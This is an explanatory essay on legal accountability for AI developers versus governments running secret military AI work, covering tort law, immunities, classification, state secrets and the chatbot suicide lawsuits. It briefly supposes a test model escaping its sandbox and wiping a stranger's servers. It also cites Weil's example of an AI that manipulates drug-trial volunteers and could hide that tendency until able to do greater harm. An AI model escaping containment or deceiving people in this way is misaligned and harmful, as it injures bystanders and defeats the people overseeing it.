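# Accountability channels that bind AI companies but not states at war

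## How companies are held to account and what legal protections states have

An accountability channel is a way for people outside an organization to learn what it has done and impose consequences for it. Companies that develop frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, face several. For example, people they injure can sue them, and insurers can raise their premiums. A government that builds or uses the same technology in a secret military program faces fewer. It is immune from many lawsuits, its officials can classify the evidence, and it pays its losses out of public money. Most of what outsiders know about classified work with frontier AI concerns the United States, so this section begins with American law.

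Suppose an AI model that is meant to practise cyberattacks inside a sealed test network gets out and wipes the servers of an unrelated freight company. What the freight company can do next depends on who was running the model and for whom. In company-run work, a firm was testing it for the market. In contracted work, the same firm was testing it under a government contract. In state-run work, a government agency was testing it with its own staff.

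### Seven channels and what they need

The most direct channel is the injury suit, in which the freight company sues whoever caused the damage for compensation. The developer's insurer can raise its premium after such an accident, demand precautions or refuse to renew the policy. Customers can switch to another developer. Investors can sell their shares, withhold the next round of funding, or sue if managers misled them about the risk. Employees, who often know of a danger first, can object, resign or report it. Journalists can publish what happened, which may cost the developer nothing directly but gives customers, investors and plaintiffs information to act on. Regulators can demand records, impose fines and, where a legislature has given them the power, stop a product.

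Recent American presidential orders on frontier AI have tended not to compel developers. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists a December 2025 order meant to protect developers from the cost of complying with varying state laws. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026), an order of June 2, 2026 asks developers to voluntarily share certain new models with the government up to 30 days before other partners get them. The American Bazaar (2026) reported that agencies are to use a classified benchmarking process to decide which models qualify, so some of what officials learn about company-run models may also be secret.

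All seven channels depend on the same three conditions. Someone outside the organization must have the necessary information. The freight company can see that its servers have failed, but it cannot sue until it knows whose model caused the failure. The outsider must also be entitled to act; a journalist who knows the whole story is not entitled to damages. Finally, the penalty must affect the people who decide how the work is done, because a fine that another department pays will not make a laboratory director more careful.

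### The accident at a company

The freight firm might first try to sue a company under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, in the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. A victim may sue someone who violates the Act if, for instance, the loss is at least $5,000 within a year. But the Act fits this case poorly because the relevant offences require that someone knowingly sent damaging code or intentionally entered the computer, and a developer whose model escaped from a test probably did neither. Congress also ruled out suits under the Act for negligent software design.

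An ordinary negligence suit under state law looks more promising. The freight company would have to show that the developer took too little care, and to do so it could demand internal documents and question engineers under oath. It might still lose, because courts have little experience with damage caused by autonomous software and many are reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses in negligence cases. But the victim is entitled to sue, the suit can bring out the facts, and the developer or its insurer would have to pay any judgment.

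### Suing the government

A government agency starts with much stronger legal protection than a company. Under sovereign immunity, nobody can sue a state in its own courts unless the state has consented. *The Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA)*, a guide written for Congress (Contino and Kuersten, 2023), explains that for much of American history, a person injured by a federal employee could only ask Congress for a private bill, a law granting compensation to that one claimant. The Congress of 1939 and 1940 considered more than 1,700 such bills and passed more than 300.

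The Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA), which Congress passed in 1946, lets a person sue the United States if a federal employee, acting within the scope of the job, negligently or wrongfully caused injury, death or loss of property. (A tort is a civil wrong, such as careless driving, for which the victim can claim money.) The United States is liable only if a private person who did the same thing would be liable under the law of the place where it happened. The claimant must first file a claim with the agency, normally within two years, and may go to court once the agency refuses the claim or six months pass without a decision. If the cause of an injury is hidden, the two years can start when the victim learns the cause, which makes the limit less harsh for a hacked company.

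The FTCA covers government employees but not independent contractors. If a contractor's staff ran the test, the freight company has to sue the contractor, which may have special defenses or a government promise to pay its losses. Courts sometimes struggle to tell employees from contractors. They consider factors such as how much the government controls the details of the work and who supplies the tools and workplace. Company engineers who work on government machines under daily official direction could be classified as either.

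A victim who gets past the immunity may be better off with the government as defendant, because the government can always pay. A federal appeals court upheld an award of more than $100 million over FBI misconduct that had put several falsely accused men in prison. In fiscal year 2022, the government's FTCA payments came to about $525 million. The system is weaker as a deterrent. The money comes from the Judgment Fund, a standing appropriation, and not normally from the budget of the program at fault. A judge decides the case without a jury and can almost never award punitive damages. The employee who made the mistake cannot be sued in tort or made to reimburse the government. Congress intended liability to encourage closer supervision, as Contino and Kuersten point out, but the officials in charge face consequences only if their superiors or Congress make an issue of the payment.

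### Immunities that apply in peacetime

Congress also kept the old immunity for more than a dozen kinds of claim. The discretionary function exception is the most likely to stop a suit over a state-run AI accident, because it protects policy judgments even when officials abuse their discretion. A suit fails if the court finds that the employee had a choice and that the choice was of a kind that involves public policy. In *Rich v. United States*, a prisoner stabbed by gang members argued that officials should have housed him apart from them. Federal rules allowed officials to separate inmates but did not require it, and the court held the government immune. The government has also used the exception successfully in cases about radiation, asbestos and Agent Orange, the herbicide American forces sprayed in Vietnam.

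If agency officials weighed speed against safety and decided to test the model on a network only partly isolated from the internet, their decision looks like a protected judgment. If a binding federal rule required them to disconnect the network and a technician skipped that step, the omission would not be protected, because the rule left no choice. A technician who mistyped an address probably made no policy judgment either, so a claim over that error might survive.

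An agency's immunity therefore depends in large part on how it writes its own safety rules. Courts treat a set of guidelines as leaving discretion even if a few of its provisions are mandatory, so an agency that phrases its AI safety rules as advice keeps more of its immunity than one that makes them binding. Only a federal statute, regulation or policy removes the discretion, so state law cannot make up for a missing federal rule. If the binding rule is secret, the freight company may never learn that anyone broke it.

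Other peacetime protections are narrower but could matter. A private firm may be strictly liable for ultrahazardous activities such as blasting, which means it is liable without proof of carelessness, but the government is not. Claims against the government over defective products also generally fail, on contractor or discretionary function grounds, according to Louisiana State University's law school. The hacking statute exempts lawfully authorized investigative, protective or intelligence activity by law enforcement and intelligence agencies, though it is debatable whether wrecking a third party's servers by mistake counts as "lawfully authorized".

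The FTCA also excludes claims that arise in a foreign country, and courts go by where the injury happened, not where the mistake was made. In one case, Air Force officials in California approved a family's move to a base in Spain with substandard medical facilities, and a baby was injured during birth there. The exclusion barred the family's suit. The same rule would probably apply if a model escaped from a laboratory in Maryland and wiped servers in Rotterdam. The armed forces may still pay some foreign claimants through an administrative process, and the Army's claims regulations provide several ways to do this, but the military itself decides whether to pay.

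Members of the armed forces have less legal recourse against the government than other people do. In *Feres v. United States* (1950), the Supreme Court held that they cannot sue under the Federal Tort Claims Act for injuries "incident to service". One of the three original claims concerned a towel that an Army surgeon had allegedly left in a patient's stomach. Thomas (2025), in a dissent that criticizes the decision, recounts part of the Court's reasoning: the Act makes the government liable only as a private person would be, and no private person can raise an army.

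The Feres rule has no basis in the statute's wording and applies even outside combat. In 2021 a civilian government employee, distracted by her phone, turned a government van into the path of Staff Sergeant Cameron Beck and killed him. He was off duty, riding home to lunch from an air base in Missouri. The driver pleaded guilty to criminal negligence, but the lower courts dismissed Beck's widow's suit under Feres, and in November 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear it. Sotomayor (2025), in *Beck v. United States*, called Feres hard to justify but left it to Congress to change. Justice Clarence Thomas would have taken the case, and argued that the widow should win even under Feres because riding home to lunch is not part of military service. Congress has made exceptions, such as payments for some military medical malpractice and a right to sue over contaminated water at Camp Lejeune, a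 Marine base, but none for software. If the escaped model had disabled equipment on an air base and injured an airman on duty there, the airman almost certainly could not sue the government.

### Classification and security clearances

These rules all concern who may sue and for what, but secrecy affects whether anyone outside finds out in the first place. *Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) sets the rules by which American officials classify information, or restrict it to approved people on national security grounds. They classify it as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret depending on whether its disclosure could be expected to cause damage, serious damage or exceptionally grave damage. The official must be able to identify or describe the damage, and the information must concern a listed subject, such as weapons systems, intelligence methods or technology relating to national security.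 Officials can classify information without a war, and the rules can loosen in an emergency, when an agency head may disclose classified information to people without clearance to meet an imminent threat to life.

Officials may classify information only if the government owns or controls it, or if it was produced by or for the government. That ordinarily excludes the test logs of a company working for the commercial market, but it can include a government contractor's logs and a state laboratory's records. The freight company's trouble in finding out what happened may therefore begin when the developer signs a government contract, well before the government takes over the work itself.

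Under the same order, officials may not classify information to conceal a violation of law or to spare an agency embarrassment. Outsiders can hardly enforce this, because they cannot show why an official classified a document they have never seen. Authorized holders may challenge a classification, and members of the public may request a review, with appeals to a panel of senior officials. In *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026), the director of the Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises the system, put the panel's backlog at over 1,200 appeals. More than half were there because an agency had missed a deadline.

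Agencies may withhold properly classified records from a reporter who requests them under the Freedom of Information Act, as the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Exemption 1* explains. In court, the government can invoke the state secrets privilege to withhold evidence.

To see classified material, a person needs a security clearance (an official finding of eligibility), a signed nondisclosure agreement, and a "need-to-know" the particular information. FAS's *Security-Cleared Population Continues to Shrink* (2016) gave the official count of cleared people for fiscal year 2015 as 4,249,053, and ClearanceJobs, a trade publication, has since put the eligible population above 5.4 million. But the need-to-know rule limits each of them to a small part of what is secret, and an insurance underwriter or a fund manager will rarely have a need-to-know at all. Special access programs,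 which protect exceptionally vulnerable information, restrict access further. For the most sensitive of these, an agency head may limit the oversight office's access to its director alone.

Outside evaluators can get security clearances, but the process is slow, and probably slower than official figures suggested. *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, found that much of the data reported from 2020 to 2024 underestimated how long clearances take.

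### What depends on war

Only one of the immunities in the freight company's case depends on war, although the usual contrast between AI companies and states at war suggests that war supplies most of the state's protection. That immunity comes from the combatant activities exception in the U.S. Code, which preserves the government's immunity from claims arising from the combatant activities of the armed forces "during time of war".

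Courts have read "war" to include undeclared wars. In *Clark v. United States* (1996), an Army sergeant blamed a child's birth defects on toxins in Saudi Arabia during Operation Desert Storm and on drugs and injections from the Army. Congress had authorized force without declaring war, but the court found that a state of war had existed and barred the claim.

If the model escaped during an attack on an enemy's networks in such a conflict, the exception would probably apply. A test at a domestic laboratory is much harder to describe as combat, and a peacetime operation against a foreign network would not meet the requirement of a war. But the end of a war would do little to help the freight company, because the discretionary function exception, the exclusion of foreign injuries and the classification rules would remain.

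### Britain's combat immunity

Under British law, combat immunity excludes liability for negligence by people engaged in active operations against an enemy. The UK Supreme Court's *Smith and others (Appellants) v The Ministry of Defence (Respondent)* (2013) concerned British soldiers killed or injured by explosions and friendly fire in Iraq. Some claimants blamed the ministry for failing to equip tanks properly and to train soldiers to recognize their own side. The ministry asked the court to throw out the claims before trial.

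A majority of the court refused to dismiss the claims before trial. It held that judges should read combat immunity narrowly and not extend it to planning and preparation for operations. The tank claims concerned decisions far enough from the battlefield to fall outside the immunity. A negligence claim over a death in a lightly protected Land Rover was arguably covered, and the court needed evidence to decide. In the United States, the Feres rule would have stopped such suits by soldiers at the outset.

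The British claimants won only the right to a trial, and three of the seven justices dissented at least in part. Two of the dissenters would have dismissed every claim as unsuitable for a court to resolve. Still, the majority's distinction between preparation and battle would matter for military AI. A claim that officials had bought a faulty model, or deployed one without testing it, would resemble the tank claims more than a complaint about an order given during battle.

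## Lawsuits against OpenAI and Character.AI

AI companies have no equivalent of combat immunity. Since 2024, families of people who died after long conversations with a chatbot have sued the developers under ordinary injury law, mostly on three theories. In a negligence claim, the family has to show that the company took too little care. In a defective design claim, the company may be liable for an unreasonably dangerous design even if it was careful. A failure-to-warn claim alleges that the company did not tell users about a danger it knew or should have known about.

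### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character Technologies in federal court in October 2024, eight months after her son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide at 14. The company's Character.AI service lets people talk with invented characters. According to ABA Journal's *Google and chatbot maker settle lawsuit*, Garcia alleged that one of these chatbots had drawn her son into sexualized conversations and prompted him to kill himself. She also sued the company's two founders and Google, which had rehired them. Google had not sold the chatbot, but plaintiffs in the Character.AI cases argued that it had knowingly supplied computing infrastructure and investment, according to the law firm Anderson Kill.

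In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the suit. In deciding whether to dismiss, a judge assumes that the allegations are true and asks only whether they would amount to a legal wrong. The defendants had argued that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output as speech, which Conway was not prepared to accept at that early stage. She allowed the product liability claims to the extent that they concerned the app's design and not the ideas its characters expressed. Claims against Google also survived. K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026) treats this as a sign that such suits can reach a technology's suppliers as well as the brand that sells it.

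No court decided whether Garcia's allegations were true. On January 7, 2026, the parties reported an agreement to settle. The court dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to finalize the deal or reopen the suit, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). ABC 17 News reported that the defendants also settled four more cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, and that the announcement did not include the terms. The settlement spared Garcia the risk of losing, but it also meant that engineers and executives would not have to testify at a public trial.

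### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a San Francisco state court on August 26, 2025, after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide that April. In *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), they alleged that he had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork, that it became his closest confidant, and that it gave him information about suicide methods while discouraging him from turning to his family. The suit has seven counts. Four are for defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. The others are a claim under California's unfair competition law, a wrongful death claim and a survival action, in which an estate pursues claims the dead person would have had. The Raines also sued Sam Altman, the chief executive, personally, and asked for damages and a court order requiring safeguards.

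Much of the Raines' argument was about what OpenAI already knew. They alleged that its monitoring systems had flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but that no system ever stopped a conversation, even though ChatGPT automatically refuses requests for copyrighted text. They also alleged that Altman had moved the launch of GPT-4o, the model Adam used, to the day before a Google event, leaving OpenAI one week for safety evaluation that was planned to take months.

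In October 2025 the family amended the complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* to allege, according to their lawyers' summary, that OpenAI had twice removed suicide prevention safeguards before Adam's death to increase use of the product. Ostrovsky (2025) reported in TIME that this changed the theory from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, which could raise the damages. California juries can award punitive damages only for malice, oppression or fraud.

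OpenAI answered in November 2025 that ChatGPT had not caused the death. The company argued that Adam had told the chatbot he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI also pointed to its terms of use, which forbid using ChatGPT for self-harm. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied in a statement quoted by PC Gamer that Adam had used the chatbot the way OpenAI had programmed it to act.

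By then other families had sued, and several asked the California courts to handle the cases together. OpenAI supported the request. The Raines, who had the oldest case and presumably the most to lose from waiting, opposed it. Judge Stephen Murphy granted it in the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), dated February 3. The order joined twelve cases and paused them until a coordinating judge took over. During the pause, neither side could ask the court to force the other to produce documents.

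### The suits of 2026

The coordinated group had grown to 33 cases by December 1, 2026, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). More than a year after the Raines sued, a central question is still whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI argues that it is a service, in which case product liability law would not apply and the families would have to prove carelessness. One of the newer plaintiffs is Charbel Habib, a civil engineer from Lebanon whose 15-year-old son died in April 2026. If a U.S. federal agency had run the chatbot, the Federal Tort Claims Act's exclusion of injuries abroad would probably have barred his suit.

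Some suits involve victims who never used the chatbot, and their position is closer to that of the freight company whose servers a stranger's model wiped. The estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old in Connecticut, alleges that ChatGPT fed her son's paranoid delusions before he killed her, Fortune (2025) reported. The son then killed himself, and his estate sued separately in federal court. In April 2026 a federal judge declined to defer to the state proceedings in that case, according to the Daily Journal (2026). That month, victims' families filed seven suits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, by a shooter who had discussed violence with ChatGPT.

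State governments then sued OpenAI. Florida filed in June, and on October 14 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed eight separate suits with shared lawyers and long identical passages. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims, especially to parents, that its products were safe. The states also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent. Oregon sued for $2.035 billion on November 17. The Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI* (2026) describes the suit as a response to harm to children and false assurances to parents.

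Unlike the families, a state that sues over deceptive claims can generally win by showing that the company misled the public, without proving that ChatGPT caused a particular death. Attorneys general can also sue over harms that affect many people but are too small for any one victim to bring a lawsuit.

### Where the evidence came from

The Raines learned of their son's conversations by searching his devices after he died. They say OpenAI's part in his death would otherwise have stayed hidden. Families suing over a consumer product have an advantage because they often have a copy of the transcript. The freight company would have no copy and would depend on the developer's logs.

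The Raines' lawyers also drew evidence from successive versions of the guidelines OpenAI publishes on how its models should behave. According to Futurism, the amended complaint cites documents from 2022 into 2024 in which OpenAI told ChatGPT to refuse outright to answer certain sensitive queries. The lawyers argued that OpenAI deliberately weakened this protection when it later loosened the rules.

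Staff accounts are harder to judge. The claim about one week of safety testing rests on press reports and what an employee later revealed. The states likewise cite whistleblowers who say that OpenAI knew of dangers and kept releasing models with too little testing. In the Tumbler Ridge litigation, Michigan Public (2026) reported that the families first relied on the flagging of the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning". New suits in September also alleged that public relations officials had overruled the safety team, which wanted to refer the account to the authorities. OpenAI disputes this, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). If the cases survive, lawyers can question the people involved under oath, which would test these claims better than anonymous accounts in a newspaper.

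In their October suits, the states also warn of "rogue" AI agents that commit computer crimes or deceive their users, citing OpenAI's own admissions about a 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Iowa added a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. That count comes closest to the freight company's complaint because it concerns how OpenAI conducts its development work, while most of the other claims concern what the company sold or said to the public. It also gives companies a reason to admit less about future incidents, unless a law requires them to report.

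### What the companies changed

Both companies altered their products while the suits were under way. The main changes were these:

| Date | Company | Change | Events around the same time |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI | Tighter filters for minors and reminders that characters are not real people | Garcia sued the same week |
| December 2024 | Character.AI | A separate model for teenagers | Two Texas families had sued days earlier |
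| March 2025 | Character.AI | Activity summaries for parents | Garcia and the Texas suits were pending |
| August 4, 2025 | OpenAI | Reminders to take breaks in long sessions | The Raines had not yet sued |
| September 29, 2025 | OpenAI | Parental controls | Raine was a month old; a federal inquiry and a Senate hearing had just begun |
| November 25, 2025 | Character.AI | No more open-ended chat for users under 18 | Federal inquiry, new California law, proposed Senate ban |
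| January 2026 | OpenAI | Software that estimates whether a user is a minor | Seven more suits had arrived in November |
| February 2026 | OpenAI | Removal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT | The California court had just joined twelve cases |

The lawsuits may have prompted a few of the companies' changes, but timing alone does not establish this. OpenAI published a list of planned safeguards on the day the Raines sued, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Because safeguards take more than a day to design, the suit, or reporters' questions about it, may have determined the date of the announcement without prompting the work. OpenAI had also withdrawn an excessively flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025, four months before the Raines sued, after users complained. When it retired the model altogether, it cited low use.

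Parental controls are a better candidate, since they arrived within five weeks of a suit that demanded safeguards for minors. In those weeks, however, the Federal Trade Commission also ordered several chatbot companies to hand over information, and a Senate subcommittee held a hearing. Character.AI banned open-ended chat for minors a year after Garcia sued, and cited news reports and questions from regulators. Matthew Raine and Megan Garcia both testified at the Senate hearing, so the lawsuits probably created some of the political pressure. The suits very likely sped up changes that the companies were under several kinds of pressure to make, but the internal documents that might show by how much are not public.

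Most of the changes also protect only minors. Five of the eight cases in the original petition involve deaths, according to *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a guide to the litigation on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy. Three of the five people who died were adults, aged 23, 26 and 48, whom an age limit would not have helped.

### Causation, bankruptcy and more capable models

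OpenAI's answer to the Raines shows the first difficulty with injury law, which is proving that the chatbot caused the harm. Suicide usually has many causes, and a jury has to decide whether Adam would have lived had the chatbot behaved differently. Holding the company liable is even harder when a user attacks someone else. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

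A company also cannot pay more in damages than it has, so a developer that could lose everything in an accident that kills ten thousand people has no further financial reason to prevent one that kills a million.

The safeguards in the table concern how a finished chatbot treats its users, not whether a developer should train a more capable model or how securely it should test that model before release. The Raines' claim about rushed testing and Iowa's count touch on these decisions, but a developer could settle every chatbot case without changing its most dangerous research.

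### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that courts apply strict liability to frontier AI development, as they do to blasting or keeping a tiger. He argues that negligence law is too narrow. When a driver hits someone, the court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or the car needlessly large. Similarly, a developer that carries out the usual safety tests will probably escape liability, even if its engineers know the tests are not good enough.

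Some disasters would still be too large for anyone to pay for. Weil proposes charging developers for them in advance, through punitive damages in cases where an AI system did limited harm but could easily have done far more. In Weil's example, an AI system running a drug trial cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part. Some suffer terrible side effects and sue. Neither the developer nor the drug company wanted the deception, and a more cunning system might have hidden this tendency until it could do greater damage. The court would therefore add punitive damages for the catastrophe the developer had risked.

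The arithmetic depends on how common such warnings are. Suppose a developer and its insurers could pay at most $10 billion, and a catastrophe would kill a million people. At $10 million a life, roughly the value American agencies use to weigh safety rules, the loss is $10 trillion. If near misses are a thousand times as likely as the catastrophe, an award of $10 billion for each gives the developer the same expected cost as paying $10 trillion for the catastrophe. If they are only ten times as likely, the awards cover 1% of the expected loss. Weil accepts this limit and suggests that if warnings are rare, governments may need to approve models in advance, as they do drugs.

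Such awards could slow innovation, but Weil argues that they would do so only where the expected harm begins to rival the benefits, which is when society should want developers to slow down. A harder problem is estimating the probability and size of a disaster that did not happen, and Weil concedes that the methods for this do not yet exist. A jury would hear experts whose estimates differ by factors of a thousand.

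American constitutional law is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be lawful, and in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) it forbade juries to punish a defendant directly for harm to people outside the case. A near miss that cost its victims $1 million might then support an award of $9 million, which is tiny compared with a risk of $10 trillion. Weil's side can partly reply that the Court has sometimes compared an award with the harm that was likely to result, not only the harm that did. It is doubtful that this reasoning would cover a small chance of a million deaths. Courts also normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, so awards against careful developers would probably need new legislation.

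*The limits of liability* (Weil 2024) lists further gaps. A laboratory that publishes a technique may push its rivals to hurry, and nobody could sue it if one of them then had an accident. Developers could move to countries with weaker rules. They would still do too little safety research, because much of the benefit goes to others.

Weil also calls liability a weak tool if governments nationalize the major AI laboratories, because many governments would be immune and officials respond more to political than to financial pressure. In the United States, the proposal would fail against nationalized laboratories because the Federal Tort Claims Act rules out this kind of strict liability and nearly all punitive damages.

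## The Reynolds bomber crash and the state secrets privilege

People who sue over a secret government program may get much less evidence than the families suing OpenAI, because the government can invoke the state secrets privilege. The Supreme Court set the modern rules for the privilege in 1953, in a case about a plane crash. The accident report the Air Force withheld is now public, so anyone can compare it with what officials told the judges.

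### The crash and the widows' suit

On October 6, 1948, a B-29 bomber left Robins Air Force Base in Georgia to test secret electronic equipment. An engine caught fire and the plane crashed at Waycross, killing nine of the thirteen men on board. Three of the dead were the civilian engineers Albert Palya, Robert Reynolds and William Brauner. Their widows sued the government in 1949 under the Federal Tort Claims Act, then three years old.

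The widows had to show that someone in the Air Force had been negligent, so they asked for the official accident report and the statements of the three surviving crew members. According to Chief Justice Vinson's opinion in *U.S. v. Reynolds* (1953), the Air Force first relied on a regulation that kept accident reports inside the chain of command, but the trial judge, William Kirkpatrick, ordered it to produce the papers anyway. After that order, the Secretary of the Air Force, Thomas Finletter, filed a formal claim of privilege on the ground that the plane had been on a "highly secret mission". The Air Force's chief lawyer swore that releasing the papers would seriously hamper national security and flying safety. He offered instead to let the widows' side question the survivors about anything not classified.

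Kirkpatrick asked to see the papers to decide whether they held any secrets. When the government refused, he treated its negligence as established and awarded damages. An appeals court upheld his ruling. The constitutional scholar Louis Fisher recounts in *Examining the State Secrets Privilege* that the appeals judges reasoned the government could choose between producing the evidence and losing the case, as it already had to in criminal prosecutions. They also warned that so broad a privilege could easily grow to cover records that merely embarrassed officials.

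### The Supreme Court's test

On March 9, 1953, the Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three. The government had argued that department heads could withhold any document if they thought the public interest required it, while the widows argued that Congress had given up the privilege when it allowed injury suits. Vinson's majority accepted neither argument and set out a procedure instead.

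Only the government can claim or waive the privilege. The head of the department concerned must make a formal claim after personally considering the matter. A judge then decides whether there is a "reasonable danger" that producing the evidence would expose military matters that should stay secret for national security. The judge considers what the document might reveal, given the circumstances, and need not find that it actually contains a secret.

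How closely the judge examines a claim of privilege depends on how badly the other side needs the evidence. If the need is great, the judge should not accept the claim lightly and may have to examine the documents in private. But if the circumstances alone show a reasonable danger that disclosure would expose military secrets, the judge should not insist on seeing the documents, even in private. Once the judge is satisfied that military secrets are at stake, no need is great enough to overcome the privilege.

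The majority thought the danger of exposing military secrets was plain in the widows' case, because the plane had gone up to test secret equipment and the report might mention it. It doubted that the widows needed the report. Nothing suggested that the equipment had caused the fire, so they could perhaps have proved negligence by questioning the survivors, but they had not accepted the government's offer to let them do so. The majority also rejected the comparison with criminal trials. A government that prosecutes someone has a duty to see justice done and must drop the case if it will not reveal evidence the defendant needs, but in a civil suit it can be sued only on terms it has consented to.

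Fisher's main objection is that a judge who has not seen a document can only take officials' word for what is in it. Vinson wrote that judges must not surrender control of the evidence to the "caprice of executive officers", but the Court ruled for the government without looking at the report. The offer to have the surviving airmen testify was also less useful than the majority supposed, since people who lived through an engine fire would not necessarily know what mechanics had failed to do before takeoff.

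The case went back to Kirkpatrick's court, but the widows settled before it could rule again. They received a total of $170,000, about three quarters of the original award.

### What the accident report contained

The Air Force declassified the report in 1996, according to the ABA Journal's *March 9, 1953* (2015). Palya's daughter, Judith Palya Loether, who was seven weeks old when he died, found it through an internet search in 2000, the year some accounts give for the declassification. *Herring v. United States* (Aldisert, 2005), the appeals court's decision in the case she later brought, describes the papers as already declassified when she learned of them.

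The investigators had blamed the Air Force. *Supreme Court Filing Claims Air Force, Government Fraud in 1953 Case* (Stephens, 2003) reports that the service had failed to carry out orders to modify the bomber's exhaust assembly, where the fire apparently started, and had not properly briefed the civilians on what to do in an emergency. *Original 'state secrets' case papers not 'fraud on court'* (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, 2005) adds that the papers showed negligence by the base commander, the mechanics and the crew. The papers mentioned secret electronic gear but did not describe it.

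The investigators dated their report January 3, 1949, months before the widows sued, so the Air Force knew the probable cause throughout the litigation. The widows still recovered most of their money, but for half a century they and the public did not know that the Air Force had neglected its own safety order. Knowing this might have led someone to ask whether other bombers were flying with the same exhausts.

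### The fraud claim of 2003

Loether and other heirs, including the one surviving widow, asked the Supreme Court in 2003 to reopen the case. It declined, so they sued in a lower court for the difference between the award and the settlement, arguing that officials had lied about the report. An appeals court in Philadelphia ruled against them unanimously in 2005.

Aldisert, writing for the court, set a very demanding standard for reopening a judgment that had already gone through the Supreme Court. The families had to show that an officer of the court had committed a deliberate fraud, aimed at the court itself, that in fact deceived it. Because they were in effect accusing two officials of perjury, their claim would fail if the sworn statements could reasonably be read as truthful.

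Much then depended on what "its" meant. Finletter had sworn that the plane carried confidential equipment and that disclosing "its mission or information concerning its operation or performance" would be harmful. The families took "its" to mean the equipment, which the report did not describe. The court thought "its" more naturally referred to the bomber, whose operation the report did discuss. The widows' own lawyers had read the sentence that way in their original brief to the Supreme Court.

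The court also pointed out that the report named the squadron running the project and stated that the mission needed a plane that could drop bombs and fly at 20,000 feet or higher. Fifty years later, judges could hardly tell which details like these would have interested a Soviet spy. Fisher replied that newspapers had reported on the secret equipment the day after the crash, and that officials could have blacked out the few sensitive details and handed over the rest.

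Fisher's point about blacking out details is a good criticism of the 1953 decision, but it does not show that Finletter lied. The court was probably right that the families had not proved perjury. But its reasoning encourages vague claims. A claim that covers everything about an aircraft's operation is true of almost any accident report, so it is hard to prove false later.

### When secrecy ends the whole case

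In Reynolds the government withheld particular documents, and the widows could still have gone to trial without them. In other cases the privilege, or a related rule, ends the suit. The oldest example is *Totten v. United States*, a nineteenth-century case brought by the heirs of a man whom President Lincoln had hired to spy on the Confederacy for $200 a month. The Supreme Court held that nobody can sue over a secret espionage contract. The Congressional Research Service's *The State Secrets Privilege* treats suits whose subject is secret as a separate category. But a judge may also dismiss a more ordinary dispute if it becomes clear that the parties cannot argue it without revealing secrets.

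The state secrets privilege blocked claims on both sides in *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011). The Navy had hired General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas to develop a stealth aircraft, the A-12, for a fixed price of $4.8 billion. It cancelled the contract in 1991, when the work was almost two years late, and demanded the return of about $1.35 billion. The companies replied that the government had withheld what it knew about building stealth planes. In the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, a unanimous Court held that judges could not safely examine this defense and that it would be unfair to enforce the government's claim without it. The companies kept the $1.35 billion but could not recover another $1.2 billion that a lower court had once awarded them.

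The A-12 case also gives the government its best argument for caution. Officials had allowed ten members of the companies' legal team to see material from secret stealth programs. But a former Navy official, questioned under oath, revealed secrets that neither side's lawyers were cleared to know, and copies of the transcript circulated for about a month before security officials noticed. A second session led to more disclosures. These leaks came from lawyers questioning witnesses, however, and a judge who reads a report alone takes a much smaller risk. Fisher notes that Congress passed laws in 1974, 1978 and 1980 that have judges review classified material in other kinds of cases.

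Private review does not guarantee a ruling on the merits. In a suit over mass surveillance, Judge Jeffrey White received classified evidence from the government but ended more than a decade of litigation. He concluded that any judgment would expose classified information, Courthouse News reported. By contrast, in a challenge to the no-fly list, Judge Anthony Trenga ordered officials to give him the documents and then refused to dismiss the case, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Court Denies Motion to Dismiss State Secrets Case*.

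### Zubaydah and Fazaga

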